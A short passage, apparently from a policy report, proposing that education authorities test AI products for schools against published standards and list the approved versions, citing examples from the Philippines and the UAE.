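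An education authority can easily combine the two approaches by publishing its standards, testing products against them, and listing those that pass with the version, type of account, permitted ages and date of the check. The Philippine registry form already has space for several of these details. The UAE's ministry already has criteria for digital tools in government schools and a list of AI products, so it would mainly have to test the listed products against its criteria and publish the results. Repeating the tests whenever a company changes its model would be expensive. If a ministry cannot afford to do this for twelve tools, it could do it properly for three or four.
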